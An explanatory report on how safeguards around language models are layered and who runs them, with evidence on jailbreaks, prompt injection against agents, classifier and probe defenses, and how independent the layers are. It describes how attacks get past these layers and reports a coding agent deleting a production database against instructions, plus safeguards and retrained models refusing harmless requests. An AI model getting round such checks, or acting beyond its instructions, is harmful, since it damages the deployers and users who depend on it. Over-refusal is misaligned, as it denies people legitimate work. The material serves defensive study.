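# Safeguards built into AI model providers and the loss of independent defense layers

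## What defends a language model, and who runs each defense?

A large language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that continues the text it receives. A provider is any company that trains a model or serves it to others. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models and sell access to them over the internet, and cloud platforms resell access to models that others have trained. A deployer is an organisation that builds or runs a product on a provider's model, such as a bank with a chatbot or a shop with an automated help desk. Some deployers also buy protection from a third party, usually a security company.

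Language models sometimes write things that the people responsible for them don't want, such as instructions for making a weapon. A model with access to other software can also take unwanted actions, such as deleting a database. A safeguard is any mechanism meant to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Most products have several safeguards, which are called layers when they work in series and any one of them can stop an attack. Providers, deployers and third parties can all run layers. People disagree about whether security suffers when the provider runs most of them, because layers that share a weakness can all fail together.

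### One refund request, from start to finish

An online shop might have a customer-service agent. An agent is a language model that can call other programs, known as tools, and this one can use them to search the shop's mailbox and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, says the photos are in an email from last week, and asks for a refund.

The shop's software adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends everything to the provider. The provider may first check this text with its own classifier, a trained model that labels an input or output as allowed or not. The classifier works on the text the shop sent and has no access to the shop's order records.

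The next defense is the model itself, which providers train to refuse certain requests. The same network answers requests and refuses them, with no separate component for refusals. It receives the same text as the classifier. It can also err by blocking a harmless request, which is called a false refusal when any safeguard does it. A customer who writes that the kettle "nearly killed me" might conceivably get one.

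Here the model does not refuse and produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text requesting a search of the mailbox. The model can't open the mailbox itself, so the shop's software does that and sends the email's contents to the provider. The contents pass the input classifier and reach the model, which then proposes a refund of £40.

At this point the shop can limit the tool by having its software check that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer and that the customer paid at least £40. Such a check is a rule layer, which is a safeguard made of fixed rules, such as text patterns or permission lists, with no language model in it. The deployer normally runs it, and it can consult the order database, which the provider's classifier can't. For larger sums the shop can hold the refund until a member of staff approves it. Depending on the approval screen, that person may see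 the entire conversation or just an amount and a button.

The provider's output classifier then checks the model's reply to the customer, perhaps together with the conversation before it. The shop, or a security company it pays, may run further filters on the input, the output, or both. These can be rule layers, classifiers, or LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to decide whether a text or action is safe. An outside filter receives only what the shop forwards, which can include order data but may be just the text.

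The provider can look for patterns of abuse across its traffic and suspend the accounts behind them, a safeguard that works over days instead of seconds. No shop sees as much traffic as the provider does. But in this example the account belongs to the shop, so the provider can't tell one customer from another unless the shop passes on some identifier, and suspending the account would close the help desk for everyone.

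### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its rules forbid. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, to redirect the model against its user's wishes. Some sources use the term more broadly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has applied it to inputs that users write themselves, and many writers call the hidden kind "indirect". The narrower sense is more useful for agents because it distinguishes attacks on the user from jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

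David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is so hard to fix. SQL injection is an old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers prevent it with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the email as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to favor the real instructions or by marking which parts are data, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

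Prompt injection can do more damage when the model can act as well as talk. An injected chatbot gives its user a bad answer, but an injected refund agent can send money to a stranger. David C says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Several of the safeguards above also work less well against this attack. The scammer who wrote the email may have no account for the provider to suspend, and a filter that checks only the customer's message will pass it because that message is harmless.

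David C therefore puts more weight on limiting what the system can do than on keeping bad text away from the model. One rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, this would stop the agent from issuing any refund after reading an outsider's email, which would largely defeat its purpose. A milder version would let the agent refund only the card that paid for the order, up to the purchase price.

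Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls limits like these hard enforcement because the mechanism is deterministic and often comes with guarantees. Enforcement by a model is soft because the model may not comply. The softest kind, which Baracaldo names "Pretty Please" enforcement, is writing the rule into the prompt and hoping the model follows it. Baracaldo blames this approach for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The FragFuse attack got past four agents whose access control was a prompt of this kind. It also got past three purpose-built guard systems that rely on models.

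Rule layers should not replace every other defense, because they cover only what somebody can write down exactly. A line of code can enforce "no refund above the purchase price," but "don't be hateful" can't be specified that way, and Baracaldo regards a trained model as an adequate enforcer for that kind of rule. An agent that handles both money and conversation needs both a rule layer and a trained model.

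### Why nuclear engineers want layers to be independent

Defense in depth means using several layers of protection, so that one failure does not let an attack through. AI companies have adopted the phrase. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its safety work. Nuclear engineers have developed the idea in the most detail.

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes how designers gradually came to put several physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. In a typical water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel material itself, its cladding, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment structure. The barriers alone gave too little assurance because nothing protected them, so designers added levels of protection around them, three at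 first and later five. The five levels are, in order, cautious design, control systems, safety systems, accident management and emergency measures outside the plant.

The five levels must also work independently of one another. The IAEA's 2006 safety principles state that the "independent effectiveness of the different levels of defence is a necessary element". Its design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, requires the levels to be "independent" only "as far as is practicable". The standard also doesn't allow a plant to keep operating without one level on the grounds that the others remain.

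The underlying worry is a common cause, meaning one fault, weakness or decision that disables several layers at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where a single tsunami knocked out both the emergency generators and several backup batteries. It also describes a 1961 accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in which a B-52 bomber broke up in the air and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, leaving only one switch to prevent a detonation.

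The IAEA recommends physical separation to protect against fire and flood, and diversity to protect against mistakes in design or maintenance, because two identical pumps in separate rooms still share any design flaw. Software made the problem of shared flaws worse. In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Preckshot observed that engineers could usually assume the older analog systems would fail together only through slow processes such as corrosion. They can't assume that of software, because every copy has the same bug from the first day. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) still concerns hidden design defects in digital systems.

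Sharing equipment saves money and space, so designers always have a reason to make defenses less independent. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) warns that small modular reactors, which may share a control room or a fuel pool, might be more prone to common-cause failures.

Dependence between levels also makes safety harder to demonstrate. According to the IAEA, when there are several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can check a moderate failure rate against past experience. When the levels are fewer or dependent on one another, each component has to be so reliable that the evidence becomes scarce and uncertain. The same problem applies to language models. A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks that it lets through, and the joint miss rate is the share that every layer lets through. Testers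 can measure a miss rate of one in a hundred fairly easily, but one in a million is much harder to measure. Multiplying modest miss rates gives the joint rate only if the layers err independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this condition and includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Correlated failure occurs when layers miss the same attacks more often than independent errors would produce.

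The nuclear comparison has limits. Ee and colleagues note that reactors come in a small number of well-understood designs and that their accidents tend to follow a standard course, whereas AI systems vary widely, change fast and face determined adversaries. Unlike a natural hazard such as a tsunami, an adaptive attacker studies the defense in place, adjusts to it and looks for whatever the layers have in common.

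### Five ways for two layers to be independent

Preckshot lists six kinds of diversity for reactor protection systems: human, design, software, functional, signal and equipment. For safeguards around a language model, five kinds of independence cover most cases.

A layer's mechanism is how it produces a decision. A refund cap compares two numbers, a classifier computes a score from text, and a staff member uses judgment.

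The underlying model is the network that does the judging, if the defense uses one. If the shop asks the agent's own model to check the agent's work, whatever fooled the model once may fool it again, and Baracaldo advises against the practice. Defenses can also share a model in less obvious ways. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven varied layers, including text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal state. Every layer was a function of the model under attack.

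Models that are otherwise separate can share weaknesses because of their training data. Two companies may train their filters on the same public collections of attacks and leave the same gaps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that defence in depth depends on independence, and raises the concern that the generative models used to build, defend and test software all come from much the same distribution.

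A layer's operator is whoever configures it, updates it and can switch it off. A botched update, a stolen administrator password or a policy change at one company can affect every layer that company runs.

A layer's information is the data it receives. A filter that receives only the text of an email can't detect that the order number in it belongs to somebody else. Two filters with quite different designs will both miss this if neither has the order records.

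None of the five is worth having for its own sake. Stacking pays off only when the layers fail on different inputs, the condition at the center of *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), and the five are reasons to expect that they might. For the refund agent, some pairings look like this:

| Provider's input classifier, paired with | Mechanism | Underlying model | Training data | Operator | Information |
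|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal training | Partly different | Depends on the provider | Probably overlaps | Same | Mostly the same |
| An outside LLM judge that runs on the provider's model | Partly different | Possibly related | Probably overlaps | Partly different | Often the same |
| An outside LLM judge that runs on a rival's model | Partly different | Different | May overlap | Different | Often the same |
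| A refund cap that the shop runs | Different | Cap uses none | Cap uses none | Different | Different |
| The same refund cap, hosted by the provider | Different | Cap uses none | Cap uses none | Same | Different |

The last two rows differ in one column. If the shop hands its refund cap to the provider, the rule and the order data stay the same, but a problem at the provider could now disable both the cap and the classifier. If the shop instead replaces a judge built on a rival's model with the provider's classifier, it loses a separate operator, a separate model, and perhaps separate training data. But a shop whose only check is a second call to the agent's own model might be better protected by a classifier that the provider trained separately, even though the provider would then run everything.

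If thousands of deployers make the same switch, they also create a monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same system and one flaw exposes them all. No single deployer can see this risk by looking only at its own system.

Moving a safeguard to the provider always changes who operates it. The move may also change the safeguard's mechanism, underlying model, training data and available information. The effect on security depends on which of these change and how much each one helps keep the layers from failing together.

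## How far have these defenses moved into the providers?

Providers now offer deployers a wide range of safeguards, but most are off until a deployer sets them up. The ones that are always on tend to cover a few severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Providers have also bought some security startups, but security and networking companies bought the best-known makers of outside filters.

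### What providers and cloud platforms supply

Refusal training comes with nearly every commercial model, but deployers have to set up most other safeguards themselves. OpenAI has offered a free moderation service since 2022. A deployer sends it text, gets back scores for categories such as violence or self-harm, and decides how to act on them. In October 2025 OpenAI added Guardrails, an open-source library of checks for jailbreaks, personal data and other problems. The deployer installs the library and picks which checks to run.

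The big cloud platforms sell similar tools. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails lets a deployer write a policy, such as a list of blocked topics, and attach it to a model. Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for attacks and sensitive data. Microsoft's Prompt Shields check user input for jailbreaks and documents for prompt injection. For the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure, Microsoft turned on the jailbreak check by default but left the document check off. An online shop with a refund agent would want the document check most, since a scammer's instructions would arrive by email.

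The table shows the settings as of late 2025, except for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Companies can change these defaults at any time.

| Safeguard | On by default? | Works on other companies' models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | No | Yes, since it accepts any text |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | No | Some |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | No | Yes |
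| Azure Prompt Shields | Jailbreak check yes, document check no | Yes |
| Google Model Armor | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | No |

The cloud tools work on other companies' models, so the provider of a safeguard can be a different company from the one that trained the model. A business that runs Claude behind Bedrock Guardrails depends on Anthropic for the model's refusals and on Amazon for the filter, while one that runs Google's Gemini behind Model Armor depends on Google for both. Only the second business relies on a single company, though both could accurately report that providers supply all their safeguards.

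### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are "the same underlying model." Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work.

When Fable's safeguards flag a query, a weaker model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity queries go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5 in most Claude applications. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to configure this fallback themselves.

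So the provider can set these safeguards separately from the model, and doesn't have to train a second model to serve a second group of customers. The product page's benchmark table also suggests this, because it labels several results for another model, Opus 5.5, "without safeguards." The table directly compares the two versions once, on a test of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A gap that small could be chance, and it suggests that the safeguards rarely interfered with those tasks. The cybersecurity rows give a score only for Mythos, so they don't show how much the safeguards limit Fable in that area.

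Anthropic has already used this freedom to adjust. When it launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Some of those sessions presumably contained real misuse, and users whose queries triggered the safeguards still got an answer from a weaker model, so the figure is not a false-refusal rate. Anthropic later revised the biology safeguards and reported substantially fewer false positives. Deployers benefited without building anything. Those whose legitimate work is still affected can apply for adjusted safeguards, but Anthropic decides who gets them.

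Anthropic by default keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to monitor it for misuse, which is a problem for banks, hospitals and others that want a provider to retain nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise in which the data stays in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and automated monitoring runs there. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers. It wants to monitor traffic partly because an attacker who has stolen a company's login looks like that company until somebody notices abnormal behavior.

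This arrangement gives the customer control of the data, but Anthropic still supplies the detection system. The system will also come with the model on other companies' platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. A deployer that buys Claude through Amazon to avoid relying on Anthropic directly would still rely on Anthropic for this layer. The system was not yet available when Fable 5.2 came out. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention and add the monitoring later.

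These safeguards do little for the refund agent. Neither a query about a broken kettle nor a polite email asking for the money to go to a different card should trigger a biology or cybersecurity safeguard. Anthropic runs these safeguards because a very capable model could help somebody build a weapon or attack a power grid, which would mostly harm people who are not Anthropic's customers. A wrongly paid refund harms the shop, and catching it requires the shop's order records, so the most useful defense against that sort of loss is still largely the deployer's job.

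### Who bought the security startups

In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was buying Promptfoo, whose software attacks a deployer's AI system during development to find its weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) said that over 25% of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools and that it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents. It also promised to continue the open-source version. The deal was then still subject to the usual closing conditions.

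Deployers use Promptfoo to test their systems for problems such as prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leaks. It doesn't block attacks on a live product, so it isn't a layer in the sense used here, and the purchase took no runtime filter away from an independent owner. But the purchase gave a provider control of a popular tool for checking whether filters work, including on products built with rival models, which creates a possible conflict of interest.

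Anthropic's October 2026 deal with Opaque Systems has even less to do with jailbreak filters. Opaque works on confidential computing, in which a program runs in a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's operator can't see into. The hardware can also produce signed evidence of how the data was handled, called attestation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Opaque could use this to prove it had no access to its customers' data. Such technology might suit Anthropic's new monitoring system, which has to examine data the customer holds. It keeps data secret, but a model running inside a sealed processor can still follow a scammer's instructions.

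Reports differ on whether Anthropic bought Opaque or mainly hired its people. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) called it an acquisition. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported that Anthropic was taking on both the technology and the teams. *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026), published on a Japanese security news site, reported that Anthropic was taking on the team while Opaque moved to close down. If that account is right, Opaque's other customers may have to find a new supplier, regardless of the deal's legal form.

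Security and networking companies bought most of the makers of runtime filters. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in August 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, F5 bought CalypsoAI and Check Point bought Lakera. None of these five buyers is a major developer of language models, so a deployer that used Lakera's filter on an OpenAI model still had two separate operators after the sale. But if the deployer already bought its firewall from Check Point, it may have lost some independence between the filter and the firewall, because one company's mistake could then affect both.

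### Investors are still funding independent vendors

Three outside vendors announced a total of $275 million in funding in about a month in 2026. Investors would have little reason to fund such vendors if they expected providers to absorb the whole market.

Zenity announced the largest of the three rounds, $125 million, on August 3. Intel Capital, one of its investors, published the announcement as *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026). It describes a product that covers agents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. A single provider has less reason to build controls for its competitors' agents, but a company whose staff use four brands of agent may well want one set of controls for all of them. Zenity says the product "deterministically allows, modifies or blocks an action" after working out what the agent intends. A permission list is deterministic, but judging intent probably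 takes a trained model, so at least part of the product may be open to the same kinds of deception as the agents it monitors.

HiddenLayer followed on September 2 with a $100 million funding round. Its software checks models for tampering before a company deploys them and monitors live systems for prompt injection and attempts to steal the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* put the company's total funding at over $155 million and linked to news of a $140 million round for Alice, which also sells model defenses and guardrails.

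The next day, AIR Security came out of stealth with $50 million. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, described its product as a firewall for the add-ons that agents use, such as plugins and the servers that connect them to outside tools. The product looks for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and software that someone has tampered with upstream. A provider's text classifier might catch the malicious instructions but would have more trouble judging whether a plugin requests more access than it needs.

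Providers and independent vendors are also less separate than a list of owners suggests. Microsoft, which sells Prompt Shields, invested in HiddenLayer through its venture fund, M12. HiddenLayer (2026) also said that it helps an unnamed "leading frontier model provider" secure more than 700 million weekly users. So a provider's safeguards may contain an outside vendor's technology. A deployer that bought HiddenLayer's product to back up that provider's defenses could end up relying on the same vendor for both layers, perhaps with the same blind spots.

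### How much has moved, and what nobody has counted

Providers have expanded mainly by building their own safeguards. Of the seven acquisitions above, providers made two, and neither brought in a runtime filter. Security and networking companies made the other five. The list covers only well-known deals, but it fits a market in which larger security companies are absorbing many small vendors while new vendors keep raising money.

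Who owns these defenses matters less than how widely they are used, and the public figures on use are poor. HiddenLayer reported more than 50 new customers in a year and a more than tenfold rise in recurring revenue, but didn't publish the revenue it started from. Promptfoo's Fortune 500 figure covers companies that trust its testing tool, some of which may have no independent filter. Funding rounds are even weaker evidence of use, since they reflect what investors hope customers will buy.

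It would be more useful to know what share of deployed products have at least one working layer from outside the model's provider, and whether that share falls after the provider adds its own safeguard. Customer counts don't measure this. A bank may pay for an outside filter but use it on only one chatbot out of twenty, or leave it recording attacks without blocking them. A small shop may have no vendor but still have an excellent refund cap written by one of its programmers, which no market survey would pick up.

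Records of past attacks can't yet fill the gap either. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, nearly a third of organisations were not sure whether they had had an AI-related breach. HiddenLayer sells a remedy for that uncertainty, so it has an interest in the result. But if the figure is roughly right, many deployers that dropped an outside layer would struggle to tell whether they had become less safe.

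## What can a provider's safeguards do that outside ones cannot?

A provider can inspect a model's internal state, retrain the model and watch for attacks across all its customers. It can also protect deployers who would never install safeguards themselves. Outside companies can do little of this, which is the main argument for letting providers run most of the defenses. Anthropic has published two papers with detailed tests of the classifiers it uses to guard Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

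### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers, and automated tools translate and paraphrase them and add known jailbreak techniques. The team trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the input, and the other scores the reply at every token and can stop it partway through.

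Both classifiers work on text alone, so an outside company could build something similar. But Anthropic had two resources that outsiders usually lack: a version of its model not trained to refuse, which wrote the harmful examples, and real Claude.ai traffic for measuring refusals.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it useless as a product.

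The team then built a cheaper and less strict version aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only refusal training, and less than 5% of the time once the classifiers were on. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. This version was tested only against automated attacks. The human attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the earlier version, which was too strict to sell, so their results don't show how well the less strict one resists human attackers.

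### Probes and two-stage screening

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that further testing had broken a later version of the two-classifier design, with testers finding four universal jailbreaks after 27 hours of work on average. The output classifier judged replies without the questions that prompted them, and some harmful replies look harmless out of context. To fix this, the team built an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the conversation before it. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

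Anthropic cut the cost by using the model's own internal state. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

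Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

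A probe that works in real time must score every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph. The team gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training to keep a single odd token from flagging a harmless reply.

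In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final score is a weighted average of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. Because the probe can only escalate an exchange, not refuse it, Anthropic can set its threshold for suspicion fairly low. In December 2025, the team tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

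The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
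| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but by its own figures the oldest of these four designs already refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the probe. When used alone, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers.

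Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system without finding a universal jailbreak. That is good evidence of its robustness, but the design with a small classifier in front also survived its bounty program before experts working outside the program broke it with a lot of effort and automated tools.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from past attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though all of them were trained on much the same data. So a provider can make its own layers somewhat less likely to fail together by having them use different information. But recorded attacks can't adapt to the defense, and researchers have seen a probe fail once attackers targeted it.

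Whoever runs a model can build probes for it, and that isn't always the model's developer. A deployer can build one for an open model on its own servers. But if it rents Claude through Anthropic's API, it gets only text back, so neither it nor any security company it hires can build one.

### Independent tests of provider safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak different models for certain kinds of malicious request. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts the times for some models at 10 minutes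 and 7 hours, six months apart.

The testers still broke every system they tried. In February 2026, AI Security Institute researchers also introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of expert work a less reliable measure of how hard a system is to break, since a computer can run for hours at little cost. Seven hours of expert work will deter a casual attacker but probably not a well-funded group. Once somebody has found a jailbreak, others may be able to reuse it in seconds.

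Davies also found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort instead. This favors companies that can afford a large safeguards team, as the leading providers can. But the tests did not compare provider safeguards with outside ones, so they don't show that an outside company with the same budget would do worse.

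### Retraining the model against prompt injection

An outside filter can block an email that contains hidden instructions, but it can't make the model less likely to follow them. A provider can do that in training by showing the model documents with planted instructions and rewarding it for ignoring them and finishing the user's task. Every deployer that moves to the new version then benefits without changing its own defenses.

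The results have improved, though unevenly. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which the user types, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside material. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one indirect attack in 35. OpenAI's previous generation was also weaker against indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

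Anthropic reports progress too. Its June 2026 model, Mythos 5, got the best result then seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company. But Anthropic said that, overall, the model resisted attacks on agents about as well as its predecessors, and its scores on coding and computer use were between theirs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

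Attackers can also try more than once. VentureBeat highlighted figures that Anthropic published in February 2026, when its models were weaker than today's. In one test, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others. For a shop that accepts email from anyone, the result after 200 attempts matters more than the result after one, but few providers include it in their headline figures.

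Providers are hard to compare on these numbers because each chooses its own tests and reports them differently. An outside benchmark, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, suggests that no provider has solved the problem. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in simulated office tasks. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a claim that promotes the benchmark but also suggests that Google's defenses are strong. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in showing that models remain vulnerable.

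Retraining can make a model worse in other ways. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but also refused more harmless ones in the same tests. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A deployer that wants better resistance to injected emails has to accept the model's other changes too, and may need to repeat its own tests after each upgrade.

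### Seeing attacks across all customers

Suppose a scammer sends one carefully worded email to each of a thousand shops. Each shop sees only one and may not notice anything odd. If all the shops use the same provider, the provider receives a thousand similar messages and has a much better chance of spotting the pattern. It can then add the attack to its training examples, retrain its classifier and deploy the new version for every customer at once. If the attacker has an account with the provider, the provider can also close it.

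The classifiers described above suit this kind of response. Sharma and colleagues designed theirs so that the team can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain when a new threat appears. Providers also use real traffic to check new models. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, some from production traffic. It found that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

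Scale also helps a provider measure false refusals. A shop with 2,000 conversations a month and a false refusal rate of 0.05% would expect one false refusal a month. It would need years of data to reliably tell that rate from 0.07%, while a provider could collect enough in an afternoon.

Still, there is much less public evidence for this advantage than for classifiers. The papers and system cards above don't report how long a provider takes to block an attack for everyone after first seeing it, or how many repeat attacks this prevents. An attacker whose account is closed can also open another one. A security vendor that protects agents built on several companies' models also has a wide view, and may see an attack on one model before it reaches another, although it can't close the attacker's account with the provider.

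### Protecting deployers who install nothing

A two-person shop is unlikely to buy an outside filter and may not know such filters exist, but it gets the provider's safeguards if they are on by default. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, such safeguards cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. Probes make default protection much more practical because they take so little compute that a provider can screen every exchange without charging extra. Experience after Windows began to ship with its own firewall and antivirus also gives some support to protection by default.

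Default safeguards vary even for a single model. Anthropic adds safety instructions to the system prompt in its own app, Claude.ai, and found that they made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface with no system prompt. A small company that builds on the interface has to write its own instructions, so it may get weaker protection than someone using the app.

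A provider's mistakes also affect everyone who uses its model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) pointed to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, which showed that the model's cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points. The points were lost on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, because Anthropic had again chosen a wide safety margin. A safeguard that is always on could be worse than an optional one for a developer whose tasks keep triggering it.

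paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the weaker fallback model that answers flagged queries. If so, a safeguard against one kind of misuse can leave a deployer more exposed to another by handing its work to a model that is easier to attack.

### Rules that only the deployer knows

The best results above concern only a few grave harms. Attackers tried to get past Anthropic's classifiers with eight or ten questions about weapons, and AISI's 40-fold difference applied only to certain kinds of request. A classifier that is very good at recognizing questions about nerve agents may be useless against refund fraud.

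Improving the classifier wouldn't solve this, because an honest request and a fraudulent one can have identical words. The customer who bought the kettle might write "Please send the £40 to my new card", and so might someone trying to steal the refund. Telling them apart requires the shop's order records, and only the shop can decide whether it pays refunds to new cards, after 30 days, or without a photo.

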